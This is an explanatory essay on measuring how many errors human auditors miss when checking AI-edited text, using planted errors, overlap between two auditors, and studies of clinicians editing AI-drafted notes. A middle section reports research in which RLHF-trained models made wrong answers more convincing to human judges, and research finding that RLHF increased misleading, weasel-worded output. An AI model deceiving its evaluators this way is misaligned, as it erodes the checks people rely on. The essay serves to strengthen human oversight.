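The operator can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. Someone alters the claims in 40 sound edits, for example by deleting a hedge or an attribution, and mixes them into the sample without telling the auditors which they are. If the auditors flag 28 of the 40, their catch rate is 70%. If they also find 21 altered claims that weren't planted, the sample probably contains about 30 such claims in total (21/0.7).

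The estimate is rough because, with 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 55% and 82%, which would put the total anywhere from 26 to 38. A clean result is also weaker evidence when checkers miss errors. By the earlier formula, ruling out an escape rate of 1% takes 299 clean checks if checkers catch every error, but 427 if they catch 70%.

The average can mislead if the planted errors are a different mix from the real ones. Suppose 20 of the 40 altered a number and 20 removed a hedge, and the auditors caught 19 of the numbers but only 9 of the hedges. The average is still 70%. But if 3 of the 21 real finds are numbers and 18 are hedges, the better estimate is

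$$\frac{3}{0.95} + \frac{18}{0.45} \approx 43$$

The operator should therefore plant several errors of each kind and calculate a catch rate for each.

Planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Altered claims from earlier audits are realistic, but they may be easier to spot than average because somebody already noticed them. If planted errors turn up every few minutes, auditors may look harder than usual, and the catch rate will then overstate how many errors they normally catch. Spreading the planted errors thinly over many ordinary edits is safer. The operator must also remove them before publishing anything.

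### Estimating misses from two auditors' overlap

Two independent auditors provide an estimate without any planted errors. Suppose all of Ana's 20 flags and Ben's 15 are real altered claims, with 10 on both lists. Ben found 10 of Ana's 20, so his catch rate is about 50%, and his 15 finds imply a total of 30. In general,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers each auditor found and $m$ is the number they both found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Ana and Ben found 25 different altered claims between them, so about 5 remain.

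The formula assumes that the errors Ana misses are no harder for Ben to find than any others, but they usually are. If the edits contain another 20 changes too subtle for either of them to notice, their lists and the estimate of 30 stay the same, but the true total is 50. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, although it can be too high if the auditors have different strengths. If Ana is good with numbers and Ben with hedges, for example, their lists will overlap less.

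The *STORYSUMM* results allow a rough test. The sentence-by-sentence freelancers found 35 faulty summaries and the researchers found 43, with 24 in common, which implies about 63 in total. After the third check, the known total was 60. The estimate was evidently much closer to the true total than the 54 that the first two groups had found, though nobody knows how many all three groups missed. The first two groups worked in different ways. Two auditors trained together on the same rules would probably miss more of the same errors.

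An operator can compare the results of both methods. If the overlap between auditors' findings implies that each auditor catches 80% of altered claims, but they catch only half of the planted hedge removals, they are probably missing many of the same hedge removals.

### Errors that become harder to see

A catch rate measured on one model's edits may not apply to the next model's. Wen and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write answers that people approve of. Collecting human approval for every answer would cost too much, so they used automatic substitutes. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer was written before or after training. They had three minutes for each story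 question and ten for each program.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general-purpose reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. Approval rose in all three settings, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing.

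Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported serious problems with the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model hadn't seen the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general-purpose reward, using the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defend the reward model's limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

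The rerun didn't include human judges, so it doesn't change the original finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained model. But the critique does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The flawed version is still relevant to editing, because a grader that scores an edit without seeing the source is in the same position as that reward model.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction and also increased the model's use of empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The study did not measure how often people failed to notice such language.

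Neither study involved editing, but retraining the writing model could lower the catch rate, which is reason enough to measure it again after each retraining. If the operator still assumes a catch rate of 70% when it has fallen to 35%, they will underestimate the number of altered claims by half.

### Doctors who edit machine-written notes

Some hospitals now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, which the doctor corrects and signs. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared drafts with final notes in 62,811 sections from University of California clinics. They looked for 536 hedges and related terms in the passages that clinicians had reworded, and scored whether each section had become more or less certain.

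| Change in reworded passages | Sections |
|---|---|
| Towards uncertainty | 3,440 (5.5%) |
| Towards certainty | 2,516 (4.0%) |
| Hedges changed, with no overall shift | 612 (1.0%) |
| No change to hedges | 56,243 (89.5%) |

The clinicians most often replaced "likely" with "possibly". This fits the finding by Belem and colleagues that models tend to overstate certainty, but it is weak support. The reworded passages also grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. By these figures, hedges went from about 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words, so much of the increase in hedges may reflect longer text. The list of hedging terms also includes "or" and "if", which often have nothing to do with doubt.

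The study can't show what share of errors the clinicians caught, because nobody established what they should have changed. The 56,243 sections in which they changed no hedges could all have been correct, or thousands could have contained an overconfident diagnosis that the clinician didn't notice. The changes they made aren't necessarily corrections. A clinician may add "possibly" because the draft misreported the conversation, because a test result arrived later, or to protect against a lawsuit.

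The number of changes also depends on the reviewer. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how much they changed the wording of their drafts. Most made moderate changes, 28 made very large ones, and 4 made almost none. Those four may have received excellent drafts or may have signed without reading, and their edit counts would be low in either case. Finding out would require comparing the signed notes with recordings of the consultations, or planting errors in drafts from simulated consultations and counting how many the clinicians correct.
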